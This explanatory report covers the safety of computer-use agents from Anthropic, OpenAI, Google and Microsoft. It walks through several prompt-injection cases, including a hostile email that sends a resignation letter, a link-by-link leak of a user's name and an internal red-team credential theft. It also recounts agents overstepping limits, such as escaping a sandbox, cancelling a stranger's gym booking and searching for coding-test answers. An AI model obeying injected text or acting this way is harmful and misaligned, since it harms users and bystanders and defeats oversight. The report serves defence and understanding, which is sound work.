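# Safety guidance for computer-use agents and how outsiders can assess the threats

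## How computer-use agents work and what their makers publish about safety

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a browser or desktop by reading the screen and issuing clicks, keystrokes or code. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as filling in a form or sorting a folder of invoices, and the agent carries out the steps. Because the agent acts in the user's accounts and files, a mistake may cost money or delete something before anyone notices. A chatbot that only answers questions can mislead its user, but the user still decides what to do with the answer.

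Four large companies make the agents that most readers will encounter. Anthropic has Claude Cowork, OpenAI has ChatGPT Work, and Google has Gemini Spark and auto browse, a feature of its Chrome browser. Microsoft has Copilot Actions, which works on local files in Windows. Microsoft's *Copilot on Windows* (2025) says the feature began reaching volunteer testers in November 2025. Each company also publishes vendor guidance, which is advice on what data to give the agent, which actions to allow it and where to run it.

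### The agent loop

Language models produce text and cannot operate a computer themselves. When an agent clicks a button, the model writes a request for the click and a separate program, the client, performs it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for programmers, explains that the client translates the model's request into an action on the machine, captures the result and returns it to the model, which never connects to the machine directly.

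A small exercise in OpenAI's developer guide makes a good illustration. The task is to create a visitor badge for someone called Mira, on a web page with one text box and one button. With screenshots, the run goes like this:

1. The client sends the model the task and a screenshot of the page.
2. The model returns a proposed action, a left click at the position of the "Name" box.
3. The client checks the proposal against its rules and performs the click.
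4. The client takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the model proposes typing "Mira".

The cycle then repeats for the button. Once a screenshot shows the finished badge, the model returns a written answer instead of an action, and the run ends. (In OpenAI's own version, the client sends the page's text rather than a picture.) Anthropic calls this repetition, which needs no user input, the "agent loop".

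Google's developer guide describes the same cycle. Google's models give positions on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000, whatever the size of the screen, so the client must convert them to pixels before it can carry out a click. On a display of 1,440 by 900 pixels, for example, a proposed click at (450, 120) becomes a click at (648, 108).

Developers can intervene when the client checks each action before carrying it out. In the badge exercise, OpenAI's client permits only typing "Mira" into that one box and clicking that one button. It then checks that the page shows "Badge ready: Mira" instead of relying on the model's report of success. Google labels some proposed actions as allowed, needing the user's confirmation, or blocked, but these labels only help if the developer's client acts on them.

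Newer models can combine several actions in one step. Claude often returns, say, a click, some typing and a screenshot in a single response. Anthropic advises developers who want human confirmation to place it before each action, because a single batch can complete a multistep operation. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts for the client to run, which may contain loops and conditions. These scripts are harder to review than a single click.

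### Reading, writing and the basic terms

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*, a help article for ordinary users, divides an agent's tools into two groups. Read tools let the agent take in content, for example by opening an inbox or taking a screenshot. Write tools let it change something, for example by deleting a file, creating a calendar invitation, running a command or clicking. Anthropic treats write tools as riskier, though the damage from a failure depends on both. An agent's reach, which many security writers call the "blast radius", is what it could read or change if it went wrong.

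OpenAI counts typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, even though a user might think of typing as preparation for pressing "Submit".

Prompt injection is an attack that gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the instructions are in content the agent reads, such as a web page, and direct when they come through the user. Microsoft calls the indirect kind cross-prompt injection, or XPIA.

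Anthropic gives the example of a user who wants a summary of the day's email, in which one message contains an order to transfer $1,000. Such an attack works only if the agent can both read material from outside the user's trust boundary and take an action that could hurt the user. The trust boundary separates sources the user controls from sources an outsider can write to. Even the user's own inbox is outside the boundary, because any stranger can put text in it.

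A connector lets an agent use another service, such as Gmail or Slack, without going through the screen, often using a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude tries a connector first, then a browser, and uses the screen only when neither works, because working through the screen is slower and more error-prone.

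A sandbox is an enclosed environment that limits which files, programs and networks running code can access. Egress control is narrower and limits only which outside addresses or services a system may send data to. An approval prompt is a request for the user's permission before the agent takes an action. Cowork shows one before Claude uses each new desktop application. Least privilege is the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task needs. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) applies this rule to agents, stating that an agent must never have more rights than the person who started it and that its permissions should be "granular, specific and time bound".

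### Where an agent can run

Some agents work on the vendor's computers. Anthropic runs Cowork tasks in a temporary environment on its servers. This environment cannot reach the user's home or company network, and Anthropic removes it when the session ends. Google offers a remote browser for Gemini Spark. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, a task in this browser can continue after the user closes the laptop, but it pauses when a website asks for a sign-in until the user takes over.

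By contrast, sign-in is seldom an obstacle for an agent in the user's own browser. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* warns that auto browse has access to the same sites as the user, including those where the user is already signed in. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes a middle option, a browser that runs on the user's machine but keeps its state separate from Chrome. OpenAI directs users to a Chrome extension when a task needs their existing logins.

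On the desktop, the agent operates ordinary applications. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* includes mild examples, such as finding over-budget categories in a spreadsheet or starting a playlist. Anthropic warns that its version has no sandbox between Claude and the user's applications. Microsoft's agent workspace for Windows instead gives the agent its own account and runs it in a separate Windows session while the user keeps working. The setting is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and this enables it for everyone who uses the machine.

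Developers who build their own agents usually supply either a virtual machine (a software imitation of a whole computer) or a container (a lighter enclosure). Anthropic's sample version uses a container holding a small Linux desktop with programs such as Firefox and LibreOffice.

Many current products combine these places within one task. A Cowork session in Anthropic's cloud can open folders on the user's computer through the desktop app. Gemini Spark may move from the local browser to the remote one if the user's device shuts down during a task. Even when ChatGPT works locally, messages and task context may end up in the cloud, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. Where the code runs is therefore a poor guide to what an agent can affect, and Anthropic instead bases its advice on what Claude can read and do.

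### From developer experiment to desktop product

Anthropic opened the first public test of computer use in a leading AI model on 22 October 2024. Its announcement, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024), called the feature experimental and error-prone, and encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Using only screenshots, the model completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer work. There was no consumer product, and the programmer Willison (2024) pointed out in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* that developers had to provide the machine for the model to control. The safety advice of the time was therefore written for programmers.

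OpenAI's Operator followed on 23 January 2025 as a preview for a limited group of users, who could have it order groceries or book a table in a browser. OpenAI opened the underlying model to selected developers that March. The model scored 38.1% on OSWorld at the time, and OpenAI recommended human oversight outside the browser because the model was not yet reliable there. Both scores belong to models that their makers have long since replaced, so they don't measure what agents can do now.

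The next products could do more. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* described an agent that could run commands and create files on a virtual machine. Google released a computer-use model for developers, Gemini 2.5, in October 2025. OpenAI also released a browser, Atlas. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, its agent could not run code in the browser, download files or access other applications on the computer.

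Those limits did not carry over to the products of 2026. Cowork appeared in January, and Anthropic later let it control the user's computer directly, at first for Pro and Max subscribers on macOS (Engadget, *Claude Code and Cowork can now use your computer*). On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, which can click, type and move files across a user's desktop applications (OpenAI, *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). It scheduled Atlas to stop working a month later (OpenAI, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*). Google brought Spark to the Mac and promised that it would access only files the user permits (Google, *Gemini Spark updates*). At the end of July, Coimbra and Dsilva (2026) announced in *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* that Spark could use a person's logged-in accounts with permission.

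| Maker | Agent for the public | Where it can act | For developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Cowork | Anthropic's cloud, a built-in browser or Chrome, desktop apps | Computer use tool |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT Work | OpenAI's cloud, a built-in browser or Chrome, desktop apps | Computer use through the Responses API |
| Google | Gemini Spark, Chrome auto browse | Remote browser and computer, Chrome, files on a Mac | Computer Use tool for Gemini |
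| Microsoft | Copilot Actions (preview, late 2025) | Agent workspace in Windows | Agent connectors for Windows |

As the products moved from programmers' test machines to family laptops, much of the guidance began to address everyday users instead of programmers. In 2024 the main advice was to isolate the machine. In late 2026, the advice for Cowork users covers which folders to connect, which applications to block and when to approve actions by hand.

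### The documents and their readers

Consumer help articles are the documents most people will see. They are written in plain language for the account holder, and much of their content concerns the user's own conduct. In them, Anthropic holds users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including scheduled tasks that run while they are away, and Google holds users responsible for mistakes and unexpected purchases. Cowork comes with all of Anthropic's paid plans, but Anthropic limits desktop control to the individual ones, so an employee on a company plan may be reading warnings about a feature the plan lacks.

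Developer guides are written for programmers who build agents on a vendor's model, and they often describe settings that are important for safety. For example, both Anthropic and Google can scan screenshots for injected instructions. Anthropic does this automatically unless the developer contacts the company to opt out, while Google does it only if the developer turns it on. Someone using a product built on either model would have no easy way to tell whether the scan is on.

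A system card is a developer's report on the tests and safeguards of a particular model or product. Researchers and regulators read system cards more than customers do. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), still a clear example, sorts the dangers by source (harmful requests from users, mistakes by the model, and attacks from websites) and reports tests for each.

In one test, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 typical requests and counted 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. OpenAI also had outside specialists red-team the model, which means attacking it with permission to find its weaknesses. OpenAI cautioned that their findings might not capture the worst cases because it had advised them to avoid causing real harm.

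Engineering posts explain how a vendor has built a protection, for readers with some technical background. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025), for instance, commits the company to defending the agent workspace under its longstanding rules for fixing security flaws. This commitment is firmer than the general cautions in a help article, and outsiders can hold Microsoft to it.

Vendors revise their web pages as the products change, sometimes within weeks. One version of OpenAI's *Computer Use* covered only macOS and excluded the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland at launch. By July 2026 OpenAI was offering its new desktop app worldwide on Mac and Windows. Advice that a company copied into its policy in the spring could have been out of date by summer.

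On 1 May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), announced joint guidance on agentic AI, which includes computer use, with the US National Security Agency and the cyber security authorities of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to the law firm summary A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the New Zealand centre's page for the document, lists risks from an agent's own behaviour, its components, its integrations and the systems that rely on it.

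## Threats from injected instructions, users and the agent itself

An agent can do harm because its user directs it badly, because the model misbehaves, or because an outsider attacks it. This division comes from Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering post about the company's own designs and failures. OpenAI's system card for Operator used nearly the same division in 2025.

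User misuse can be careless or malicious. A person may tell the agent to skip an annoying check, or to run a destructive command they don't understand. Model misbehaviour is harmful action that nobody requested. Outside attackers work through the tools, files and networks the agent uses, either by prompt injection or by conventional attacks on the software around the model.

Misbehaviour does not necessarily become less dangerous as models improve. According to Anthropic, weaker models misread situations and make obvious errors, while stronger ones err less often but are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often by getting around restrictions nobody thought to write down. The company has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task and search a project's history for the answers to a coding test.

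In May 2026 NCSC-NZ and five partner agencies sorted the dangers into five categories, according to what fails in an organisation's systems, and gave a scenario for each.

| Category | What fails | The agencies' scenario | What starts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs | A procurement agent with wide access approves payments for an intruder | An outside attacker, through a compromised tool |
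| Design and configuration | The system is insecure from the start | A support agent relies on old permission checks, and an intruder moves on to billing and refunds | An outside attacker, through a third-party component |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in unexpected or exploitable ways | An agent that installs security updates also deletes firewall logs on request | A malicious insider |
| Structural | Linked agents and tools spread faults | Agents overload the system, accept one another's false outputs and pick a harmful tool | A small flaw in coordination |
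| Accountability | Nobody can trace the cause of an action | Several agents together produce a wrong payment or record, and scattered logs hide which one erred | An error, with no attacker |

The two schemes' categories don't match. The agencies put the deletion of the firewall logs under behaviour, but Anthropic would call it user misuse, since an insider asked for it and the agent's permissions allowed it. Accountability has no counterpart in Anthropic's list, because it concerns what an organisation can find out afterwards. Knowing who started an incident is therefore not enough to determine what the organisation has to repair.

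### The confused deputy

The procurement scenario is an example of a confused deputy, a program with extensive rights that uses them on behalf of someone who has few. In the agencies' story, the organisation gave the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts to reduce friction, and reviewed that access only at launch. Other agents came to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromised a minor tool the agent used and sent carefully worded requests, and the agent changed contracts and approved payments, which the attacker could not have done directly. Detection was delayed because the logs recorded permitted actions by a trusted agent.

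A computer-use agent usually acts with the user's access rights. In a logged-in browser, it can send the user's mail and open the user's documents. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent has some chance of using those rights, even a stranger who knows only the user's email address.

### How a hostile email takes over a task

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) includes a demonstration against the agent in Atlas, the browser that OpenAI has since retired. Put in terms of the agent loop, the attack goes like this:

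1. The attacker emails the user. The message contains instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive.
2. Later, the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply.
3. While working on that task, the agent comes across the hostile email. Its contents reach the model together with the user's request.
4. The model treats the instructions in the email as authoritative and proposes the actions needed to send the letter.
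5. The client performs those actions in the user's own account. The chief executive receives a resignation, and the agent never writes the out-of-office reply.

The attacker needed neither a password nor a browser flaw, and did not have to be online when the agent read the message. OpenAI found the exploit with an automated attacker it had trained to find such attacks, and used the exploit to strengthen the agent's defences.

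Besides email, OpenAI lists attachments, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums, social media posts and ordinary web pages as ways for injected instructions to reach an agent. The instructions need not be visible to a person. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports that soon after the Atlas browser launched, researchers steered its agent with a few words hidden in a Google Doc.

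### Why a model cannot reliably tell data from instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what should come next. The developer's rules, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email are all in that sequence. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that models are useful because they follow instructions in content. A user may well want an agent to open a colleague's document and carry out the steps in it, which a model that ignored every instruction in a document could not do.

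Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a field meant for something harmless, such as a name, and the database runs it. Developers can stop this completely by sending their own commands and the user's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text as a command.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies behind the May guidance, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the analogy encourages developers to expect a fix like the one for SQL injection. A database handles commands and data differently, so engineers can keep them separate. Inside a language model there is "only ever 'next token'", so there is no built-in separation to enforce. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden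 text telling the model to approve the candidate, the model has to infer from context which words to obey.

The same hostile message may fail on one run and succeed on the next, and an attacker can keep rewording it. Training a model to resist injection therefore gives weaker assurance than separating commands from data in a database, which can rule out a whole class of attack. Developers who rely on training can show only that the attacks tried so far seldom work.

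Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which an attacker directly tricks a model into producing something embarrassing or forbidden, such as a recipe for napalm. He complains that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as the vendor's problem. In an injection, the user is usually the one who loses data or money.

### Two conditions, three conditions and the Rule of Two

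If developers cannot rely on the model to spot an injection, they can instead ask what the agent would need to do harm after reading one. Anthropic gives the simplest answer, which is that the agent must be able to read outside content and take a harmful action. Anthropic calls both conditions necessary for a successful attack, but says only that attacks become "more difficult" if one is missing.

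Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a narrower test for the risk of data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He advises users to avoid combining all three.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta but covers damage as well as theft. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

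- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta would let an agent have all three only under supervision, through a person's approval or another reliable check.

An email assistant that reads the inbox and sends replies fails all of these tests. Meta suggests three fixes. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment without real data, or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Each fix removes something the user probably wanted. The first can also still let attacks through, because an attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account.

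The rules give different results for an agent that has no internet access, sorts documents sent in by strangers and is allowed to delete files. The agent lacks one part of the trifecta because it can't send anything out. It meets both of Anthropic's conditions because an instruction in one document could lead it to delete the others. Under Meta's rule, it has all three properties and needs supervision if the folder it works in holds the company's only copies of its contracts, but it can run alone if the folder holds nothing sensitive.

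Meta's example of a safer design is a research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox without any of the user's logins. The assistant is allowed to visit any site and fill in forms, because an attacker who injected instructions would have little to steal or misuse. A malicious page could still add a false statement to the assistant's findings, and Meta says its rule does not prevent this.

Whether an agent can communicate externally is harder to judge than it looks, because every request for a web page also sends an address to somebody else's server. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack on Claude's ordinary chat that Ayush Paul published in July 2026. Claude's tool for fetching web pages could not open an address that Claude had made up, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet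 and a notice telling AI assistants to identify their user by spelling out the name. Claude followed the links one at a time and so gave the site the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since fixed the vulnerability.

David C endorses a stricter principle, which came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes content from someone, its rights should drop to those of that person. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no more power over the user's account than the stranger. This principle would have stopped the resignation letter. It would also stop the assistant from looking up the user's calendar to answer the stranger's question, so developers who adopt it give up some of the convenience that sells these products.

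### When the user delivers the attack

All of these rules depend on knowing which text to distrust. That judgement failed in an internal red-team exercise at Anthropic in February 2026. A researcher emailed an employee, in what looked like ordinary collaboration, and asked them to run a ready-made prompt. The employee pasted the prompt into Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, which runs on the user's machine.

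The prompt was mostly routine setup steps, but it included an instruction to read the file holding the employee's cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude completed the theft 24 times.

This was a direct injection, because the attacker's words arrived through the user. Anthropic explains that its defences in the model depend on detecting a mismatch between the user's intent and instructions in other text. An instruction to send credentials would stand out on a web page that the user had asked Claude to summarise. Here it was part of the user's request, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing.

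The figure of 24 out of 25 comes from runs that all used one prompt, so it measures how reliable that attack was once someone had launched it. It does not measure how often employees would fall for such an email, or how often Claude would obey a cruder request. On a strict reading, Willison's and Meta's rules cover this case, since text copied from an attacker's email is untrusted wherever the user pastes it. But a system that treats everything the user enters as trusted will not apply them.

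Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would have worked, such as blocking the outgoing transfer or denying the agent access to the credentials file. Neither limit depends on interpreting what the user wants.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team members added a traceable marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

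### Harm without an attacker

On 10 August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that an AI assistant had removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list. According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, a man named Andrew was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, with Anthropic's Claude as the model. OpenClaw is not an Anthropic product. Andrew wanted a place in a popular class, and the agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed.

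Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that, as a test, it had cancelled the reservation of the person in first place, and that Andrew was now third. He told it to undo the change, but it could not, so the other person would have to rejoin at the back. The gym's software did not allow users to make bookings or join waiting lists for each other, but it did allow them to cancel each other's reservations.

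Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) says the cancellation came after Andrew's request to move up, while The Next Web says it came before. The order affects how much he is to blame. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that no legitimate feature of the system offered what Andrew had asked for. The software company would not discuss specific security matters with the ABC, so the public account comes largely from Andrew and the agent's messages.

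Later testing makes the behaviour itself easy to believe. The security firm Aikido Security built a mock booking site with similar flaws and gave the task to Claude Opus 4.6 running on OpenClaw. According to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026), the agent got round the site's seven-day booking limit in nine of ten runs. In two runs it then cancelled another member's confirmed booking. Ten runs of one model, with its extended thinking switched off, are weak evidence of how often agents now on sale would do this, but they show that an agent can cancel a stranger's booking without any hostile instruction.

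The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), whose cyber security centre co-wrote the May guidance, treated the gym case as specification gaming, which means achieving an objective through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. In the guidance, the agencies give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and disables security updates because they require restarts.

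Rules against injection do not apply here because the agent read no hostile text, and Meta says that its rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. The person who suffered the loss had also never agreed to deal with an agent. Vendor guidance that asks users to protect their own files and money does little to protect such a person.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives a less dramatic business example. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which was never part of the task. OpenAI expects that an employee would recognise the new commitment and ask someone, and that conventional software would stop because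 no rule covers it. An agent, however, may infer that renewing the subscription serves its goal. As in the gym example, a check on what the agent can technically do would not stop the renewal, because the system allows it.

### Poisoned memory and misplaced trust between agents

Injected text can outlast the session in which the agent reads it. Agents increasingly keep material from one session to the next, including notes about the user, project instructions, working folders and the saved state of scheduled tasks. Anthropic warns that an injection in any of these will load again each time the agent starts. By then the user may have deleted the email that carried it. OpenAI lists context and memory poisoning among the failures that companies should test for, and notes that the harmful influence may carry over to other tasks and other users.

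Poisoned memory undermines rules that assess risk one session at a time. Meta treats a new session, with a fresh context window, as a clean start. But if an agent saves a stranger's instruction to its memory on Monday, Tuesday's session contains untrusted content even if the agent opens no outside page. A developer who looks only at Tuesday's inputs will think the session is safer than it is. Scheduled tasks are especially exposed because nobody may be watching when the old instruction takes effect.

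Splitting a task among several agents can improve security. A sub-agent might read untrusted web pages and pass on only structured facts, such as a price and a delivery date, so that the main agent never sees the raw text. But Anthropic points out that this creates a new route for injection if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than it would trust the page. A hostile page could lead the sub-agent to report a false bank account number for a supplier. The main agent would receive the number as a finding from its own system, and a filter that checks only web pages would let it through.

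NCSC-NZ and its partners describe the same weakness in terms of permissions. If one agent fully trusts another, whoever compromises the trusted agent can affect both. Errors can spread the same way when one agent invents an answer and the next accepts it as true. Anthropic describes poisoned memory and misplaced trust between agents as growing threats, but reports no incident of either in its own products.

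### Defences in and around the model

Vendors train their models to resist injection. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desired behaviour, to teach Claude to refuse malicious instructions even when they sound authoritative or urgent. OpenAI retrains its agent against the attacks that currently succeed against it. Training makes a model less likely to obey a hostile message, but attackers who can try repeatedly are still more likely to succeed. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, and 5–6% of the time when they had 100 attempts and could adapt.

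Content classifiers check material for likely injections before it reaches the model. A classifier can be a smaller, faster model that does only this job. In Cowork, Anthropic scans all untrusted content that enters Claude's context. Anthropic prefers to check tool results as they arrive, even though this slows the agent down, because the logs may not reveal an attack later. Once an injection has led an agent to send data away, the logs show only a successful, authorised request.

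A filter that looks for known phrases is easy to evade, and David C warns against relying on one. Marking outside content as data, for example by enclosing it in tags, makes injection harder but does not rule it out. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks. He argues that this is a failing grade in web security because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through.

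Screenshots need their own check because hostile text may appear in an image the agent processes. Google offers an optional scan that blocks execution when it finds hidden instructions, but it was still off by default in September 2026. The scan works only with Gemini 3.5 Flash and later models, and the first sample program in Google's guide, which beginners are likely to copy, does not turn it on. It covers only screenshots, and Google advises developers to add separate safeguards for what users type and what other tools return.

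Some defences examine the agent's proposed actions instead of its inputs, so they may catch misbehaviour that no outsider caused. Claude Code has an automatic mode in which a classifier approves or blocks commands. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses about 17% of overeager actions, and describes it as one layer of protection inside a sandbox, not a substitute for one.

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be, because detection, training and marking all try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. David C advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. David C also fears that prompt injection will follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked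 around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases. It took a decade of breaches before better defaults made SQL injection rare.

OpenAI reaches a similar conclusion but is more optimistic. It compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering, which are also "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but it expects to keep lowering the risk by finding new attacks before criminals do. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Nolan that such testing can catch obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying dynamic. He wanted much clearer boundaries on what these systems may do and whose instructions they should follow.

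These statements all date from December 2025, and the measured results have improved since. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newer models in Claude Code's automatic mode. This is good evidence that attacks have become much harder, but it does not refute David C's argument, which is about whether anyone can guarantee that the next attack will fail.

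Willison would like to believe the result but wants more independent confirmation. He describes a possible attack in which a malicious software package's instructions require the user to download model files with a second package before running the tests. The second package steals the user's data. An agent asked to run the tests would have an ordinary reason to follow those instructions, and Willison is not sure how any version of the automatic mode could prevent the theft.

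## What an agent can read and where the data goes

An attacker who hijacks an agent can steal only what the agent can read. Even without an attacker, most of what the agent reads goes to the vendor's servers, because the model runs there. Much of the guidance for users is therefore about which files, accounts and applications to keep away from the agent.

### Connected folders

Claude Cowork can fetch a file from the user's computer only after the user connects the folder that contains it. Anthropic suggests setting up a dedicated working folder and keeping financial documents, credentials and personal records out of it. Claude can read, change and permanently delete files in a connected folder, so Anthropic also recommends backups.

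Suppose a user keeps a spreadsheet of unpaid bills in a connected folder and asks Cowork for a one-page summary. The file's contents take this route:

1. The request starts a session in a temporary environment on Anthropic's servers.
2. Claude asks for the spreadsheet through the Claude Desktop app, which must be open on the user's computer. The request succeeds only if the user's folder and permission settings allow it.
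3. The contents travel to Anthropic's servers. The model reads them there, and any code that Claude writes to process them runs there too.
4. Claude delivers the summary to the session, where the user can preview and download it.
5. When the session ends, Anthropic removes the temporary environment.

The original spreadsheet stays on the user's disk after the environment is removed. The summary and the conversation about it, which may quote the figures, also remain, because Anthropic saves Cowork sessions and files to the user's Claude account so that people can continue their work on another device.

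Some long-standing users may not expect their files to leave their computers. On Anthropic's individual plans, tasks that users started on their own computers before 6 October 2026 still run there, while new tasks run in the cloud. Files in a folder that someone connected when the work was local may now go to Anthropic's servers.

### Screenshots and files outside the connected folders

Anthropic warns that during computer use, Claude can open, change or delete files outside the folders a user has connected, through any application the user has approved. For example, if a user connects only a folder of bills but approves a word processor, Claude could use that program's "Open" menu to reach every other document the program can open.

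Anthropic blocks some applications by default and advises users to block other sensitive ones, such as banking and dating apps. But if Claude clicks a link in an approved application, the link opens even when it leads to an application the user never approved. Claude could therefore start with permission to use only a mail program and open a browser that is signed in to the user's other accounts.

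In the version for Claude Code, Anthropic warns users before they approve an application that gives access to the file system, the command line or the system settings. The warning is useful because approving one of these applications can give the agent access to much more than the application's own documents.

Claude's screenshots may also contain material unrelated to the task. For example, if a user asks for one email, the screenshot may show the senders and subject lines of 20 others.

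A task with 20 actions, taken one at a time, produces 21 screenshots under the procedure in Google's developer guide. Google's sample code also sends the address of the current page each time, and that address may contain a search term or the name of a document.

OpenAI advises developers to keep credentials out of screenshots and page text. That is difficult when the user wants the agent to find a secret. In one of OpenAI's practice exercises, the model opens the details of a fictional parcel and reports the locker number and pickup code. The model has to read the code to report it, so the code has to go to OpenAI.

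### Logged-in browser sessions

In December 2025 OpenAI recommended that users of its Atlas browser choose logged-out mode when a task did not require an account. For other tasks, it suggested signing in only to the sites the agent needed. The advice makes sense for any browser agent.

Logged-out mode would have stopped the resignation-letter attack because the agent could not have opened the mailbox. But the agent also could not have written the out-of-office reply the user wanted. The mode is well suited to comparing prices or reading public pages, but it can't handle the many tasks that involve the user's accounts.

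According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Cowork*, the browser built into Cowork is separate from the user's own browser, logins and tabs. Users can give up much of this separation in one step by importing cookies, the small files that keep a browser signed in. They can also sign in to a site once and stay signed in across sessions. A login needed for one task then remains available during later ones, when the agent may be reading pages written by strangers.

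Claude in Chrome works in the user's own browser. When a Cowork session runs in Chrome's side panel, Claude can see the page the user is on, even if it is behind a login, and the session stays in the user's history. Anthropic tells users to be deliberate about which tabs they have open and strongly advises against using either browser for tasks that involve sensitive information.

### Connectors, office add-ins and saved memory

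Once a user sets up a connector, Anthropic keeps it linked across sessions and devices. Someone who linked a mailbox for a single task in June may forget by December that the agent can still read it. In *AI apps want the keys to your computer*, Komando (2026) advises people to disconnect unused services and review their permissions monthly, since software updates can add new ones.

Connectors also send data out. To search a customer database, for instance, the agent has to send it a query, so the company that runs the database learns something about the task. Plugins can widen access, because a single plugin may contain several connectors and sub-agents. Some plugins and extensions include programs that run on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other software there. Cowork's folder settings may not restrict what such a program can read. Anthropic advises users to choose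 verified extensions from its directory and to check the permissions each one requests.

Anthropic's add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint can pass information between the two programs while Cowork is running. Claude might analyse figures in a workbook and move a chart into a presentation without being explicitly asked to move it. Because the user has opened both files, this may not look unusual, even if the workbook contains staff salaries and the presentation is for clients. Anthropic advises against working with sensitive information in the add-ins while Cowork is active.

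Memory gets less attention. Anthropic's safety article for Cowork users has ten sections of precautions, but none covers what Claude remembers between sessions, even though the company's engineers have warned that injected instructions can persist in memory. Memory also raises a privacy question unrelated to attacks. When it is on, Anthropic can give users a monthly recap of the topics they spent time on, their most active day and their peak hour. The company can therefore infer habits that users never described.

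### What companies may keep and who else receives it

Developers who build agents on OpenAI's models can ask the company not to store the model's responses by turning off a setting called "store", as OpenAI's practice exercises do. But OpenAI warns that this "does not remove every form of data retention" and refers developers to its data controls and to exceptions for images. Those exceptions are especially relevant to computer use because screenshots are images.

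A developer could also leave storage on without noticing. OpenAI's longer sample program, in which the model writes scripts to operate a desktop, doesn't mention the setting. Anyone who copies that program gets whatever default OpenAI applies. The customer who uses the product has no obvious way to find out which setting the developer used.

Some developers rent a browser or desktop from another company instead of running one themselves. OpenAI lists four providers: Browserbase, Browser Use, Daytona and E2B. Each has its own data policy, which OpenAI's settings do not change. If a travel agency built a booking assistant this way, a customer's passport number could pass through the agency's software, the provider's browser and OpenAI's model before it reached the airline.

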